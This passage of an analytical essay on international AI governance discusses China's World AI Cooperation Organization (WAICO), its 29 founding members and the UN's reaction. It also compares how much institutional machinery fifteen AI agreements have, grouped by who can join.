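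Poorer countries may also want a seat so they can change the agenda. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen AI agreements and institutions. None of the eight Western or like-minded ones made helping poorer countries catch up a central aim, but six of the other seven did. This difference helps explain why critics of Bletchley's guest list wanted a different agenda as well as more signatories.

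### China's own organisation

A dissatisfied government can try to change a forum from inside, or it can build another one. Guey and colleagues call the second choice "competitive regime creation", a term from the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane. Their main example is the World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, which China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in Shanghai in July 2025.

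The Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020 mostly by advanced economies, describes itself in terms of human rights and its members' shared democratic values. WAICO would be open to any sovereign state, whatever its values or political system, and would focus on giving poorer countries access to AI and the skills to use it. Taiwan would almost certainly be excluded, since China does not regard it as a sovereign state. Recognition would then decide who could join, as it did at Washington and Bletchley.

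Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reported that the signatories besides China were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) described WAICO as an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system. Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

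UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing anyway. He called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His approval may help WAICO present itself as a partner of the UN, although the two could compete for the same governments' attention.

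So far, an open invitation has not produced a wide membership. WAICO has 29 founding members, about 15% of the UN's membership. Roughly as many states attended Bletchley, and more than twice as many belong to the G7's Friends Group. None of WAICO's founders is a G7 country. Guey and colleagues had predicted that WAICO would appeal mainly to developing countries and share few members with the Global Partnership. The list of founders broadly fits that prediction, although Brazil and Serbia belong to both organizations.

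Exclusion alone does not explain WAICO, because China also wanted to write rules itself. It announced its Global AI Governance Initiative before Bletchley, where it had a seat, and before the leaders met without it in Seoul. Brazil and Indonesia had also been at Bletchley. Exclusion from older groups such as the G7 and the OECD may have mattered, as may American restrictions on chips. Giving China more seats in Western-led forums might have weakened the case for a new organisation without removing China's reasons for wanting one.

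The founding agreement is also better evidence that members are dissatisfied with other forums than that they support any rules. The aims Xinhua reported, that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, do not require members to restrain their developers. A government that wants training places or Chinese technology has good reason to join even if it has no strong view on who should govern AI.

### Membership and institutional machinery

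Guey and colleagues also scored how much institutional structure each of their fifteen cases has, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The table groups the scores by who can join and adds an average for each group.

| Who can join | Cases and scores out of 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Any state | WAICO 1, China's 2023 initiative 1, UNESCO recommendation 3, UN Dialogue and panel 3 | 2.0 |
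| States that share certain values | Global Partnership on AI 4, Council of Europe convention 4, G7 Hiroshima Process 3, network of AI safety institutes 3 | 3.5 |
| Other clubs | Bletchley 2, Seoul 2, statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies 1 | 1.7 |
| States in one region | EU AI Act 5, African Union strategy 2, guide by the Southeast Asian group ASEAN 2 | 3.0 |
| States with certain capabilities | OECD principles 4 | 4.0 |

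Universal forums average 2.0 for institutional strength, compared with 3.5 for groups with a values test. Most of this gap comes from Chinese proposals, which make up half of the universal cases and scored 1 each. Without them, the universal average rises to 3.0. The clubs without a values test score lowest of all, so small membership does not seem to produce stronger institutions. Bletchley and Seoul were meetings, while the Global Partnership was a standing organisation, and that difference probably matters more than how many states could join.

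The sample is also small. Guey and colleagues chose prominent examples from a field with more than a hundred institutions, and they did not formally test whether other researchers would give the same scores. They rated WAICO in June 2026, before any country had signed its agreement. A signed charter and a list of members would probably raise its score, which would noticeably change the average because the group has only four cases.

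An agreement's institutional machinery is also a poor guide to whether it is strict. The G7's Hiroshima Process scored 3, although its code is voluntary and sets no limits. The Washington naval treaty would probably have scored only 2, for its charter and defined membership. It had no secretariat, budget or voting rules, yet it led three navies to scrap battleships.
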